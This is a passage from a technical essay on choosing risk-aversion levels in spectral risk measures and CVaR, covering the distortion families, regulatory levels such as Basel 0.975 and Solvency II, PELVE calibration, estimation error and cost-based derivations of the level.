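The dual power family has the simplest interpretation, because its measure is the expected worst loss in k independent draws. If a single draw exceeds some amount with probability p, the worst of k draws exceeds it with probability 1 − (1−p)^k, since it stays at or below that amount only if all k draws do. With k = 2 the measure has φ(u) = 2u, and the 17.28 million in the ten-case example is the company's expected loss in the worse of two independent years. With k = 20 it is the expected loss in the worst of twenty.

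In the exponential family, k sets how quickly the weight falls as outcomes get milder than the worst case. With k = 20, each move of five percentage points towards milder outcomes divides the weight by about 2.7.

The proportional hazard family is named after the hazard rate, the rate at which losses that have reached a given size stop there. Raising every exceedance probability to the power 1/r divides the hazard rate by r, as if losses were more likely to keep growing. With r = 2, making an event 100 times rarer reduces its weight only by a factor of 10.

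The Wang transform converts each probability to a position on the normal curve and shifts it by λ standard deviations. A normally distributed loss with mean m and standard deviation s then has the value m + λs, where λs is the margin for risk.

### Weights at 1 per cent and at one in 100,000

With the parameters below, CVaR, dual power and exponential weighting give rare events nearly the same weight. The multiplier is the weight divided by the probability.

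| Measure | Weight at p = 1% | Multiplier | Weight at p = 1 in 100,000 | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | 0.200 | 20 | 0.00020 | 20 |
| Dual power, k = 20 | 0.182 | 18.2 | 0.00020 | 20 |
| Exponential, k = 20 | 0.181 | 18.1 | 0.00020 | 20 |
| Proportional hazard, r = 2 | 0.100 | 10 | 0.00316 | 316 |
| Wang transform, λ = 1 | 0.092 | 9.2 | 0.00055 | 55 |

At a probability of 1 per cent, proportional hazard and the Wang transform give about half the weight that the other measures do. In the three-outcome decision they give values of 102 and 95, against 208 for CVaR, 189 for dual power and 188 for the exponential. At one in 100,000 the order reverses, with the proportional hazard weight about 16 times the CVaR weight and the Wang weight nearly three times. Proportional hazard overtakes CVaR at a probability of one in 400, and the Wang transform at about one in 1,400. An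 analyst who compares the families only on moderately rare events could easily pick the one that weights very rare events most heavily.

### The slope at zero

The difference comes from the slope of g at zero, which equals φ(1), the weight on the worst outcome. Because g is concave, the multiplier g(p)/p grows toward this slope as p shrinks. The slope is 1/(1−α) for CVaR, k for dual power and k/(1−e^(−k)) for the exponential, which is 20 to seven decimal places when k = 20. It is infinite for proportional hazard (with r above 1) and the Wang transform (with λ above 0). At one in a billion, the proportional hazard multiplier with r = 2 is about 31,600 and the Wang multiplier with λ = 1 is about 290, while the other three remain at 20.

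If the slope s is finite, the risk measure never exceeds CVaR at level 1 − 1/s. The distortion function g(p) is at most the smaller of sp and 1, which is the distortion function of CVaR at that level. Van Beesten shows that when one distortion function is nowhere above another, its risk measure is never higher for any loss. Dual power with k = 20 therefore never exceeds CVaR at 0.95. The two are practically equal for catastrophes much rarer than one in 20.

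An infinite slope changes how a risk measure weighs rarity against severity. A 1 per cent chance of losing 1,000 and a one in 100,000 chance of losing a million both have an expected loss of 10. CVaR at 0.95 rates both at 200, and dual power with k = 20 rates them at 182 and 200. Proportional hazard with r = 2 rates them at 100 and 3,162, and the Wang transform with λ = 1 rates them at 92 and 548. A decision-maker who thinks that a disaster a thousand times larger but a thousand times rarer is worse than its expected loss suggests would need something like an infinite slope to express this at every scale.

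The same feature can make the measure hard to use. Under proportional hazard with r = 2, adding a speculative scenario with a probability of one in a million gives it a weight of one in a thousand, so the decision may depend on probabilities that nobody can estimate. The measure can also be infinite. Acerbi notes that a bounded φ and a finite mean are enough to keep a spectral measure finite, and *The Natural Banach Space for Version Independent Risk Measures* (2013) likewise treats losses with a finite mean as the natural domain of CVaR. Proportional hazard with r = 2 can be infinite even when the mean is finite, for example when the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x^1.5. The Wang transform stays finite for all power-law losses with a finite mean, because its multiplier grows more slowly than any power of 1/p.

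Like the probability multiplier, g can serve as an allowance for error in the probabilities, which is a possible argument for the infinite slope. A spectral measure is the highest expected loss under any distribution that gives no event of probability p a probability above g(p). CVaR allows the same factor for every small estimate, while proportional hazard with r = 2 allows a factor of 10 for an estimate of 1 per cent and a factor of 1,000 for an estimate of one in a million. Very small estimates plausibly have larger relative errors, but the square root is only one of many ways to represent this, and choosing between them would require evidence about past errors.

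### Smooth weights and saturation

A smooth weighting improves on CVaR when the catastrophe is fairly probable. The other four families all assign value to both reductions in probability that CVaR at 0.95 treated so differently.

| Measure | Fall when p goes from 10% to 6% | Fall when p goes from 4% to 2% |
|---|---|---|
| CVaR, α = 0.95 | 0 | 0.40 L |
| Dual power, k = 20 | 0.17 L | 0.23 L |
| Exponential, k = 20 | 0.17 L | 0.22 L |
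| Proportional hazard, r = 2 | 0.07 L | 0.06 L |
| Wang transform, λ = 1 | 0.10 L | 0.08 L |

The smaller reduction is still worth more under dual power and the exponential, and both come close to saturation at higher probabilities. With k = 20, a cut from 50 to 40 per cent is worth less than 0.00004 L under dual power, compared with 0.07 L under proportional hazard. The planner who rejected the first stage of a prevention programme under CVaR would therefore accept it under any of the four alternatives if the price were low enough, but that price would depend heavily on the family.

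Other difficulties with CVaR remain however smooth φ is. *The limitations of comonotonic additive risk measures* (Santos, Righi and Horta, 2022) reviews several, including a tendency towards all-or-nothing decisions. Mario Brandtner found in portfolio problems that investors who cannot borrow or sell short put either all or none of their money into the risk-free asset. Prevention can work the same way. If covering a fraction s of a catastrophe costs sc, the value of the position is sc + (1−s) × L × g(p). This is linear in s, so the best choice is full cover or none, unless the two tie. Time-inconsistency also remains. The paper cites Freddy Delbaen's proof that a time-consistent coherent measure which adds up the risks of losses that move together must be an expected loss, possibly under altered probabilities.

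### Deriving the weights from a utility function

Acerbi found nothing in finance that singles out one φ. Dowd, Cotter and Sorwar (2008), in *Spectral Risk Measures*, tried to derive φ from a utility function, which describes how much a person values each amount of money. They gave φ the mathematical form of a standard utility function and rescaled it so that the weights totalled one. They do not claim that this φ is the only one that fits.

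The exponential family comes from an exponential utility function, and k is the person's coefficient of risk aversion. Dowd and colleagues calculated the measure for five loss distributions and found that it rose with k in all of them. For a standard normal loss, it was 0.278 at k = 1, 1.080 at k = 5 and 2.467 at k = 100. The measure does not exist for one of the five, the Cauchy distribution, because that distribution has no mean, so the reported figures for it only reflect where the numerical calculation stopped. Dowd and colleagues thought it strange that the measure approaches the expected loss as k approaches 0, although one would want that for a person with no risk aversion.

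The power utility function caused more trouble. Its coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, is higher for more cautious people. For γ below 1, Dowd and colleagues used φ(u) = γ(1−u)^(γ−1), whose distortion function is p^γ. This is proportional hazard with r = 1/γ, so a higher γ puts less weight on the worst losses. For a standard normal loss, the measure fell from 1.062 at γ = 0.1 to 0.096 at γ = 0.9, so a more cautious user would get a lower risk figure. They also reported that the measure starts at zero when γ is 0 and rises to a peak before it falls. For γ above 1, this φ would break the rule that weights never fall as losses get worse, so they switched to φ(u) = γu^(γ−1). This is dual power with k = γ, and the measure rose with γ in all their examples. A user whose γ rose past 1 would have to change formulas. Dowd and colleagues called the properties of the power version bizarre and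 warned users to be especially careful with it.

Wächter and Mazzoni (2010), in *Consistent Modeling of Risk Averse Behavior with Spectral Risk Measures*, reworked the calculations and attributed the problem to the link with utility functions, not to spectral measures themselves. For a loss spread evenly between 0 and 1, the version with γ below 1 has the exact value 1/(1+γ), which falls steadily from 1 to 0.5 as γ rises from 0 to 1, with no peak. At γ = 0.1 this is 0.909, whereas Dowd and colleagues reported 0.514, which Wächter and Mazzoni suspected came from an error in the simulation.

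The infinite slope at zero is a likely cause. Dowd and colleagues divided the ranking into 10,000 slices, and at γ = 0.1 the last slice carries 40 per cent of the total weight. Leaving out that slice gives 0.511 at γ = 0.1 and 0.657 at γ = 0.5, compared with the reported 0.514 and 0.657. Analysts who use proportional hazard with simulated losses could make the same mistake without noticing.

Without the peak, the only perverse behaviour left comes from a backwards label, since 1/γ rather than γ measures caution in this family. Wächter and Mazzoni show that adding a constant to every loss cannot reverse the effect of any risk-aversion parameter, contrary to another argument by Dowd and colleagues. The weights always total one, so the constant adds the same amount to the risk measure at every value of the parameter.

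Copying the form of a utility function could not have worked in general, because expected utility weights a loss by its size, while a spectral measure weights it by its rank. Doubling the loss L in a two-outcome catastrophe doubles its spectral value, but a person with exponential utility would pay more than twice as much to avoid it. Wächter and Mazzoni conclude that φ has to come from Yaari's theory, in which risk aversion already concerns ranked probabilities. Deriving φ this way makes it a consistent description of someone's preferences, but does not determine which preferences to have.

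### Comparing degrees of risk aversion

With CVaR, a higher level always means more caution. A popular counterpart for spectral measures is the index φ′(u)/φ(u), the proportional rate at which the weight rises at position u. It is modelled on the Arrow–Pratt coefficient, the usual measure of risk aversion in expected utility theory. Brandtner and Kürsten (2015), in *Decision making with Expected Shortfall and spectral risk measures*, argue that the index does not measure risk aversion consistently. According to an earlier version, *Decision making with Conditional Value-at-Risk and spectral risk measures*, a person with a higher index may pay less for insurance or invest more in a risky asset.

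For example, the half-and-half mixture of expected loss and CVaR at 0.95 has a φ that is flat on both sides of a single jump, so its index is zero everywhere except at the jump. Exponential weighting with k = 1 has an index of 1 at every position. Yet someone using the mixture would pay up to 0.21 L for complete protection against a 2 per cent chance of catastrophe, while someone using the exponential weighting would pay only up to 0.03 L. However, van Beesten shows that for smooth weightings that are positive everywhere, a higher index at every position implies a higher measured risk for every loss. The index misleads when φ has jumps, or when one person's index is higher than another's at some positions and lower at others.

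Brandtner and Kürsten recommend comparing the running totals of φ, which amounts to comparing the distortion functions. One measure is more cautious than another if its g is at least as high at every probability. Many pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, the distortion functions of CVaR at 0.95 and proportional hazard with r = 2 cross at a probability of one in 400, so neither measure is more cautious overall. Comparisons are even harder if the person's other wealth is also uncertain. Santos and colleagues report that the ranking by the Arrow–Pratt index may then disagree with a stronger standard that the economist Stephen Ross proposed for that situation.

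Van Beesten translates a spectral measure into an equivalent CVaR level for a given kind of loss. For proportional hazard with r = 2, the equivalent level is 0.33 if the loss is spread evenly over a range and 0.63 if it has an exponential tail. If the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x², the measure is infinite and the equivalent level is 1. For dual power with k = 20, the level is 0.905 for an evenly spread loss, 0.926 for an exponential tail, and close to 0.95 for the heaviest tails that still have a finite mean. Van Beesten acknowledges that there is "no uniquely compelling aggregation rule" for reducing a mixture of levels to one number, and suggests choosing the rule to match the tail of the losses.

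### Whether a smooth weighting removes the arbitrary choice

A smooth weighting removes the arbitrary boundary between losses that count fully and losses that do not count, which helps with catastrophes probable enough to saturate CVaR. The user must still judge how much weight to give catastrophe, but does so by choosing a function instead of one number. In practice, this means choosing a family of functions and then a parameter. Acerbi accepts this openly and leaves the choice of φ to the investor's subjective attitude to risk. Dowd and colleagues, who preferred the exponential family, suggested that a clearing house using it to set margins would choose both the family and k as a matter of corporate policy.

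For rare catastrophes, the distortion function may offer no more freedom than CVaR's tail level. If its slope at zero is finite and p is small enough, the weight is the slope times p, and the rest of the curve has no effect. Someone who chooses dual power with k = 20 to avoid defending a level of 0.95 therefore gives a one in 100,000 catastrophe the same weight as CVaR at 0.95. If the slope is infinite, the user must decide how fast the multiplier on p should grow as events become rarer. CVaR users never have to decide this because their multiplier stops growing.

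Working with g makes the choice easier to examine. g(p) is the most that someone would pay, as a fraction of L, for complete protection against a two-outcome catastrophe with probability p, so each answer fixes one point on the curve. A person who would pay up to 0.2 L against a 1 per cent danger and up to 0.003 L against a one in 100,000 danger has multipliers of 20 and 300. A spectral measure can represent both answers, but no single CVaR level can. If the second answer were 0.0001 L, its multiplier would be only 10. Concavity rules that out, because the multiplier of a coherent measure can never fall as the danger becomes rarer. The person would have to revise one of the answers or give up coherence.

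## How have regulators, insurers and modellers chosen their levels?

Financial regulators have mostly chosen single levels rather than weighting functions, and the levels discussed here range from 0.70 to 0.999. Some are based on a target for how often a firm may fail. Others were chosen to match the results of an older rule or to allow for the small number of observations in the tail. Only the failure target comes close to a judgement about how much extreme losses matter.

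### Official levels and the reasons behind them

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for banks, decided to replace VaR with CVaR (which it calls expected shortfall) in its rules on trading losses. In a consultation that closed in January 2014, *Fundamental review of the trading book*, it also proposed moving the level from 0.99 to 0.975. It expected CVaR at 0.975 to capture a "broadly similar level of risk" to VaR at 0.99, with more stable results that would often be less sensitive to extreme outliers. The Committee didn't argue for 0.99 itself, so the similarity to VaR at 0.99 supports the new level only to the extent that the old one was justified.

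The Basel Committee's current rules, in *Internal models approach*, keep the level at 0.975. Banks calculate CVaR over ten days and scale it up, to as much as 120 days, for positions that take longer to sell or hedge. They must also calibrate it to the most severe 12 months in a history that goes back at least to 2007. This calibration makes the standard stricter than the same level applied to all periods. If one year in ten is that severe, and losses in other years are never as large, the worst 2.5 per cent of stressed periods are the worst 0.25 per cent of all periods.

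The default of a bond issuer is close to a two-outcome loss. The Committee set a separate charge for it because a CVaR model of price movements does not capture a sudden jump to default. In its consultation, the Committee proposed VaR at 0.999 over one year for this charge, because banks already used that level and period for the risks in their banking book, which includes ordinary loans.

Swiss insurers use CVaR at 0.99 over one year. *Swiss Solvency Test (SST)*, a page by the Swiss financial regulator FINMA, explains that insurers model possible changes in their balance sheets over that period to find how much capital they need. Swiss Re's *Methodology and valuation* calls the result a "99% shortfall". The test aims for a high probability that an insurer can still meet its existing liabilities at the end of the year. This aim supports a high level, but 0.98 or 0.995 would fit it equally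 well.

The European Union's Solvency II rules for insurers use VaR at 0.995 over one year, so an insurer that holds exactly this much capital should run out of it in no more than one year in 200. A CVaR level doesn't correspond to a fixed frequency, because the frequency depends on the distribution of losses. An insurer that holds CVaR at 0.99 would run out in about one year in 260 if its losses follow a normal distribution, but in one year in 400 if they have a Pareto tail of index 2, where the probability of a loss above x falls in proportion to 1/x².

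American life insurers use a much lower level for part of their reserves, the funds they set aside for future claims. They simulate many economic scenarios and average the worst 30 per cent, which is CVaR at 0.70. The scenarios cover the life of the policies instead of a single year, and the insurer holds capital on top of the reserve, so the low level doesn't show that American regulators care less about extreme losses.

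| Rule | Measure and level | Period | Amount for a normal loss, in standard deviations above the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basel, trading losses | CVaR at 0.975 | 10 days, scaled up to 120 | 2.34 |
| Basel, default losses (as proposed) | VaR at 0.999 | 1 year | 3.09 |
| Swiss Solvency Test | CVaR at 0.99 | 1 year | 2.67 |
| Solvency II | VaR at 0.995 | 1 year | 2.58 |
| American life-insurance reserves | CVaR at 0.70 | life of the policies | 1.16 |

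A target failure rate can justify a level, because a regulator can compare the harm from failures with the cost of holding more capital. But this reasoning holds only if society can absorb the failures. If 1,000 insurers each held exactly the capital that Solvency II requires, about five would run out in an average year, and other firms or a guarantee scheme would have to take over their policies. The target also does not reflect how large the shortfall is when an insurer fails.

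### Matching an older rule

For a normally distributed loss with a mean of zero, VaR at 0.99 is 2.33 standard deviations and CVaR at 0.975 is 2.34. Basel's switch from the first measure to the second would therefore barely affect a bank with normally distributed losses.

Li and Wang introduced the Probability Equivalent Level of VaR and ES (PELVE), a general measure of this kind of match. *Calibrating distribution models from PELVE* (Assa, Lin and Wang, 2023) defines it as the factor by which the tail share must be multiplied for CVaR to equal the original VaR. If VaR at a tail share of 1 per cent equals CVaR at a tail share of 2.5 per cent, PELVE is 2.5.

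If a loss is exponential, with probability e^(−x) of exceeding x, then at tail share q its VaR is −ln q and its CVaR is 1 higher. When the tail share grows from q to cq, CVaR becomes 1 − ln c − ln q. This equals the VaR at q when ln c = 1, so PELVE is e, or about 2.72.

For a Pareto tail of index k, where the probability of exceeding x falls in proportion to 1/x^k, CVaR is k/(k−1) times VaR, and the same steps give

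PELVE = (k/(k−1))^k.

With an index of 2 this is 4. It approaches e as the index rises and the tail thins, and grows without limit as the index falls towards 1.

| Loss distribution | PELVE | CVaR level that matches VaR at 0.99 | Change in capital if the regulator adopts CVaR at 0.975 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from zero to a maximum | 2 | 0.980 | −0.3% |
| Normal | 2.58 | 0.974 | +0.5% |
| Exponential | 2.72 | 0.973 | +2% |
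| Pareto, index 3 | 3.38 | 0.966 | +11% |
| Pareto, index 2 | 4 | 0.960 | +26% |
| Pareto, index 1.5 | 5.20 | 0.948 | +63% |

Anderson, Xu and Zhang, in *Varying Confidence Levels for CVaR Risk Measures and Minimax Limits*, prove a result that explains why 2 is the lowest value in this table. If larger losses in the tail are never more likely than smaller ones, CVaR at level α is at least as high as VaR at the level halfway between α and 1. CVaR at 0.98 is then at least VaR at 0.99, so the matching level cannot be above 0.98. They also argue that CVaR should generally have a lower level than VaR because it already accounts for every loss in the tail. This argument supports a level below 0.99 but does not establish how far below.

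The matching level is lowest for losses with the heaviest tails. A regulator who wanted to leave every bank's capital unchanged would therefore have to give the most lenient level to the banks with the heaviest tails, which would cancel the benefit of adopting CVaR. Basel's single level leaves capital almost unchanged for normally distributed losses and raises it by about a quarter for a Pareto tail of index 2. Assa and colleagues report that Li and Wang often found an increase for real financial assets and portfolios. "Broadly similar" is a fair description for thin tails, and the increase for heavy tails is arguably the purpose of the reform.

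### One level for many insurers

A regulator has to set one level for firms whose losses have different tails. Laudagé and Sass (2026), in *PELVE from a Regulatory Perspective*, examine how Solvency II could move from VaR to CVaR. They aim to limit the change in each insurer's capital, because a large cut would make bankruptcy more likely and an insurer might be unable to raise much more capital quickly. Their methods combine either the insurers' PELVE values or their capital requirements into one common factor.

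To see how the methods differ, suppose two insurers each have a VaR of 100 at level 0.99. One has an exponential loss, with a PELVE of 2.72, and the other has a Pareto tail of index 2, with a PELVE of 4.

| Method | Common factor | CVaR level | Capital, thin-tailed insurer | Capital, heavy-tailed insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest PELVE, so that nobody's capital falls | 2.72 | 0.973 | 100 | 121 |
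| Average PELVE | 3.36 | 0.966 | 95 | 109 |
| Unchanged total capital | 3.57 | 0.964 | 94 | 106 |
| Smallest sum of squared changes in capital | 3.77 | 0.962 | 93 | 103 |
| Largest PELVE, so that nobody's capital rises | 4 | 0.960 | 92 | 100 |

The methods produce different levels because the heavy-tailed insurer's capital is much more sensitive to the level. The average weights the two PELVE values equally, but the methods based on amounts of capital give more weight to the insurer whose capital would change most. They therefore choose a level closer to the one that suits the heavier tail. The thin-tailed insurer can then hold less capital, although its risks have not changed.

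Laudagé and Sass found the same pattern in a case study of six German life insurers. They took the sizes of assets and liabilities from the insurers' accounts, added hypothetical distributions, and simulated each insurer's capital a million times. In the first model, every insurer's liabilities followed a gamma distribution, which has a thin tail. All the PELVE values were below 2.72 and within about 0.1 of each other. Apart from the two extreme methods, the choice of method hardly mattered. The average and squared-error methods changed the group's total capital requirement by less than 2.4 per cent of its equity.

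In the second model, four of the insurers had heavier tails than in the first. The largest insurer, with 40 per cent of the group's equity, now had a PELVE above 4 at small tail shares, and the methods gave clearly different levels. The average method required a substantial increase in total capital. The squared-error method and the method that preserves total capital kept the overall change small, but did so by moving the level towards the one that suited the largest insurer.

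The common level also depended on how Laudagé and Sass weighted the insurers. When they weighted insurers by assets, the largest one received 56 per cent of the weight, and the common level suited it to the disadvantage of the others. With weights inversely proportional to assets, it received only 2 per cent and had to raise more capital for its riskier tail. For mixed tails, they recommend the average method or, when the old tail share is very small, a version of the squared-error method that doesn't favour the largest firm.

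They also prove that the methods agree when the insurers are similar enough. If the losses jointly have heavy tails with a common index, every method approaches the Pareto formula as the old tail share shrinks to zero. But the squared-error method doesn't always give a single level. In one example with two agents, a range of levels did equally well.

Limiting disruption is a sensible aim for a transition, but the resulting level depends on which firms are in the market, how large they are and how they manage their risks. If the largest insurer took on heavier-tailed risks before the transition, most of these methods would lower the standard for everyone.

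### Why matching fails for a catastrophe

Matching VaR doesn't work for a two-outcome catastrophe that is rare enough. Suppose the old rule is VaR at 0.99 and the catastrophe causes a loss L with a probability p of no more than 1 per cent. VaR is then zero, but CVaR is at least the expected loss pL, which is above zero, so no CVaR level can match the old VaR. More generally, Assa and colleagues state that PELVE is finite only if the old VaR is at least as large as the expected loss.

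If p is above 1 per cent, VaR and CVaR at 0.99 both equal L, because the catastrophe accounts for all of the worst 1 per cent of outcomes. PELVE is 1, so the matching level is still 0.99. Every lower level down to 1−p also gives a CVaR of L, so the old rule gives no basis for choosing among them.

Adding ordinary losses to the model restores a matching level in some cases, but that level can be absurdly low. Suppose a firm's ordinary annual loss is exponential with a mean of 1 million dollars, so its VaR at 0.99 is 4.6 million. The matching CVaR level is 0.973. Now suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance that a catastrophe costing 1,000 million occurs instead. VaR at 0.99 rises only to 4.7 million, and the regulator would have to lower the CVaR level to about 0.63 to match it. If the catastrophe cost more than about 3,700 million, the expected loss would exceed VaR and no CVaR level would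 match.

The matching level is lower when the catastrophe left out of the old rule is worse. Matching works for ordinary trading losses because the size of losses beyond VaR can be roughly predicted from VaR. That is not true of a rare catastrophe, so a level chosen to preserve the old capital requirement would also preserve its main defect.

### The argument from data

Only about n(1−α) of n observations fall in the tail. A year of 250 daily losses leaves about six at level 0.975, between two and three at 0.99, and usually none at 0.999. The largest loss carries 16 per cent of the weight in the CVaR estimate at 0.975 and 40 per cent at 0.99. This explains Basel's point that the lower level is more stable and less sensitive to outliers.

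Longer holding periods make the shortage worse. A year contains only about 25 separate ten-day periods, so Basel allows banks to use overlapping ones, which produces more figures but adds little information. A day of heavy losses belongs to ten overlapping periods, so one event could account for all six of the worst results in a year.

Anderson and colleagues calculate how the sampling error depends on the level. For a large sample, the variance of the usual CVaR estimate is approximately

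C × (1/(1−2κ) + α) × (1−α)^(−2κ−1) / n,

where C is a constant and κ describes the shape of the tail. For a Pareto tail, κ is one divided by the index. It is zero for exponential and normal tails, and negative for many losses with a maximum. Raising the level from 0.975 to 0.99 increases the standard error by about 59 per cent when κ is zero and more than doubles it for a Pareto tail of index 3.

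The formula requires κ to be below 0.5, which means a Pareto index above 2. With an index between 1 and 2, CVaR is finite but the variance of its estimate is infinite, so even an estimate from a large sample can be badly wrong. With an index of 1 or less, CVaR is infinite at every level, so choosing a lower one does not help.

An analyst could impose a maximum loss, but the maximum strongly influences the result. If the probability of a loss exceeding x is 1/x, up to a maximum of 10,000, CVaR at 0.99 is about 561. Raising the maximum to a million increases it to about 1,021, even though the change affects only one case in 10,000. The analyst therefore has to justify the maximum as well as the level.

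Raising the level can make estimation easier. Anderson and colleagues note that the variance tends to fall as the level approaches 1 if κ is below −0.5. This happens when losses close to the maximum are fairly common. For example, if a loss is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, even a moderate sample will contain losses close to 100.

For a rare two-outcome catastrophe, changing the level does not change the proportional error in estimated CVaR, as long as the estimated and true probabilities are both smaller than the tail share. The estimate is then the observed frequency of catastrophe multiplied by L and by the probability multiplier, so if the frequency is half the true probability, the estimate is half the true CVaR. With a probability of one in 1,000 and 250 independent observations, there is a 78 per cent chance that the sample contains no catastrophe, in which case the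 estimate is zero at every level. Basel gained stability by lowering the level, but that is of little use here because the sample contains too few catastrophes, or none.

### Optimising at a lower level than the one that matters

Lowering the level can sometimes help a decision-maker find a better plan, even when they care about risk at a higher level. Anderson and colleagues tested a two-stage method that first uses the available sample to find the best plan under the original risk limit. It then calculates that plan's CVaR at a lower level and uses the same sample to find the best plan whose CVaR at that level is no worse. The second search uses more of the observations, and the limit changes with the level, so the method does not simply relax the original standard.

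Their first experiment concerned projects with ten consecutive tasks. The planner could buy overtime to shorten each task and wanted to guarantee finishing the project by a deadline, however long the tasks took. This worst-case requirement is equivalent to a level of 1. The planner had 100 observations of each task's duration.

Anderson and colleagues generated 10,000 such problems and tried levels from 0.98 down to 0.90 in the second stage. Overall, the second plan was less likely to miss the deadline, had a shorter expected completion time and was closer to the true optimum. The reduction in missed deadlines appeared as the level fell to 0.94 and remained at 0.90. The other two measures kept improving down to 0.90.

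In the second experiment, an investor wanted the highest expected return while keeping CVaR at the 0.975 level to no more than 5 per cent. Anderson and colleagues simulated returns for 66 large American stocks, using price data from 2011 to 2015 to set the averages and variances. The investor had 1,000 observations, with 25 in the tail at 0.975. The second stage used 0.95, which put 50 observations in the tail. They then tested both portfolios on 200 new sets of 1,000 observations, and repeated the whole experiment 50 times for each of three tail shapes, where fewer degrees of freedom mean a heavier tail.

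| Result on new data | 3 degrees of freedom | 5 degrees of freedom | 6 degrees of freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments in which the second portfolio had a higher average return | 86% | 56% | 48% |
| Experiments in which its return was significantly higher | 68% | 48% | 30% |
| Experiments in which its CVaR at 0.975 was significantly lower | 52% | 60% | 70% |
| Average CVaR at 0.975, first portfolio | 6.17% | 5.60% | 5.37% |
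| Average CVaR at 0.975, second portfolio | 6.16% | 5.57% | 5.34% |

With the heaviest tails, the second portfolio usually earned more at almost the same risk. With thinner tails it no longer earned more, but it was still slightly less risky. On average both portfolios exceeded the 5 per cent limit in all three settings, because the optimisation had favoured stocks that happened to look safe in the sample. Using a lower level did almost nothing to correct this.

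The simulation's assumptions also favoured the method. The stocks moved independently, whereas real stocks often fall together in a crisis. Each return came from a smooth distribution whose behaviour at 0.95 is a good guide to its behaviour at 0.975. If one stock carried a small risk of total collapse that did not appear in the sample, neither stage would detect it.

In both experiments, Anderson and colleagues used the lower level only to find a good plan. They judged the plans by the original standard, which was the guaranteed deadline in one case and CVaR at 0.975 in the other. Their results support separating the level used in a calculation from the level that expresses the decision-maker's concern, but they can't show what the second should be. Anderson and colleagues describe the choice of level as a judgement. They give the example of a manager who must decide between limiting the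 average loss in the worst 5 per cent of cases to 1 million dollars and limiting it in the worst 1 per cent to 3 million.

### Whether scarce data can justify a level

Suppose an organisation sets its level so that the tail always contains ten observations. The level is then 0.90 with 100 observations, 0.99 with 1,000 and 0.999 with 10,000. Suppose also that the organisation knows from engineering studies that a catastrophe has a probability of one in 100,000, and that it would lose L if the catastrophe happened and nothing otherwise. The most it would pay for complete protection is 0.0001 L at a level of 0.90, 0.001 L at 0.99 and 0.01 L at 0.999. It would therefore pay up to a hundred times more after collecting more data on ordinary losses, although neither the catastrophe nor the organisation's concern about it has changed.

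A supporter of the 0.975 level could reply that a regulator needs figures that banks can calculate, supervisors can check and different firms can compare. If estimates at 0.999 are mostly noise, a bank could lower its requirement by choosing a model that gives a low estimate, and the stricter standard would offer no protection. This is a good reason for a regulator to set its rule at 0.975 even if it cares about rarer losses, and the Basel Committee did worry that complex default models were producing large differences between banks.

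But it justifies the lower level only if other parts of the system deal with the losses that this level underweights, such as the requirement to use a period of stress or the separate charge for defaults. An organisation that adopted 0.975 from Basel without these protections would be copying only the most lenient part of the standard.

When data are poor, the Basel rules become stricter. Some market prices have too little reliable data for a bank to include them in its CVaR model. For each of these, the bank must propose a stress scenario at least as prudent as CVaR at 0.975 in a period of stress. If it can't produce one that its supervisor accepts, it must use the maximum possible loss, which amounts to a level of 1. This works for a bank partly because it can sell the position or collect better data if the requirement is too expensive.

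## Can the level be derived from the costs of precaution and of unprotected loss?

A failure target or an older rule can fix a level without anyone asking what more protection would cost, or how much harm an unprotected loss would do. The minimisation formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev introduced with CVaR suggests a way to derive the level from those two costs:

CVaR_α = the minimum over c of c + E[(X−c)⁺] / (1−α).

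Here X is the loss, E is the expected value, and (X−c)⁺ is the part of the loss above c, or zero if there is none. The formula lets a planner search for the best plan and the best c at the same time. It also describes a purchase of protection. Suppose a buyer pays 1 per unit in advance for c units of protection, which cover any loss up to c, and each unit of loss beyond c costs 1/(1−α). CVaR is the lowest expected total cost the buyer can achieve by choosing c.

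The probability multiplier is thus the cost of a unit of unprotected loss divided by the cost of a unit of protection. If unprotected loss costs 20 times as much as protection, the level is 0.95. If the two cost the same, paying early has no advantage, and the level is 0.

### Finding the best amount of protection

The company in the ten-case example faces equally likely losses of 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 20 and 60 million dollars. If each million of unprotected loss costs it 4 million, because it has to borrow in an emergency and halt production, the level is 1 − 1/4, or 0.75.

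| Protection c | Expected unprotected loss | Cost of that loss, at 4 per unit | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 3 | 8.1 | 32.4 | 35.4 |
| 5 | 7.3 | 29.2 | 34.2 |
| 8 | 6.4 | 25.6 | 33.6 |
| 20 | 4 | 16 | 36 |
| 60 | 0 | 0 | 60 |

The total is lowest at c = 8, which is VaR at level 0.75. This lowest total, 33.6, is CVaR at the same level. The worst quarter of cases consists of the losses of 60 and 20 and half of the cases with a loss of 8, so the average loss in that quarter is (0.10 × 60 + 0.10 × 20 + 0.05 × 8) / 0.25 = 33.6.

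The best c is VaR because the buyer should add protection only while the average saving exceeds the cost. Each extra million of protection costs 1 million and saves 4 million whenever the loss exceeds c. When c is between 5 and 8, the loss exceeds it in three cases out of ten, so the average saving is 1.2 million. Above 8, the loss exceeds c in only two cases, and the average saving falls to 0.8 million, so the buyer should stop at 8. In general, the buyer should stop at VaR, the smallest c for which the probability of a larger loss is at most 1−α. If each extra million saved 5 million instead of 4, any c from 8 to 20 would do equally well, and VaR would be the smallest of them.

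Reading the formula as a purchase also explains why CVaR saturates. In a two-outcome catastrophe, a unit of protection costs 1 and saves p/(1−α) on average, so it is worth buying only when p is above the tail share, 1−α. Above that point, the best choice is full protection. The buyer has then already paid for the whole loss, so raising p further doesn't change CVaR.

### The insurer's cost of capital

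An insurer's capital protects in a similar way, except that the insurer keeps whatever it does not use. Holding capital therefore costs only the extra return that investors demand for tying up their money. Dhaene, Laeven and colleagues (2006), in *Can a Coherent Risk Measure be Too Subadditive?*, consider a regulator who wants to set the required capital d so as to minimise

E[(X−d)⁺] + εd,

where ε is the cost of holding a unit of capital. The *Journal of Risk & Insurance* published the paper in 2008. The first term is the expected shortfall in the literal sense, the average loss that the insurer's capital fails to cover. One more unit of capital costs ε and reduces the shortfall by one unit whenever the loss exceeds d. The best capital is therefore VaR at level 1−ε, and the lowest total cost is ε times CVaR at the same level. A capital cost of 4 per cent gives a level of 0.96.

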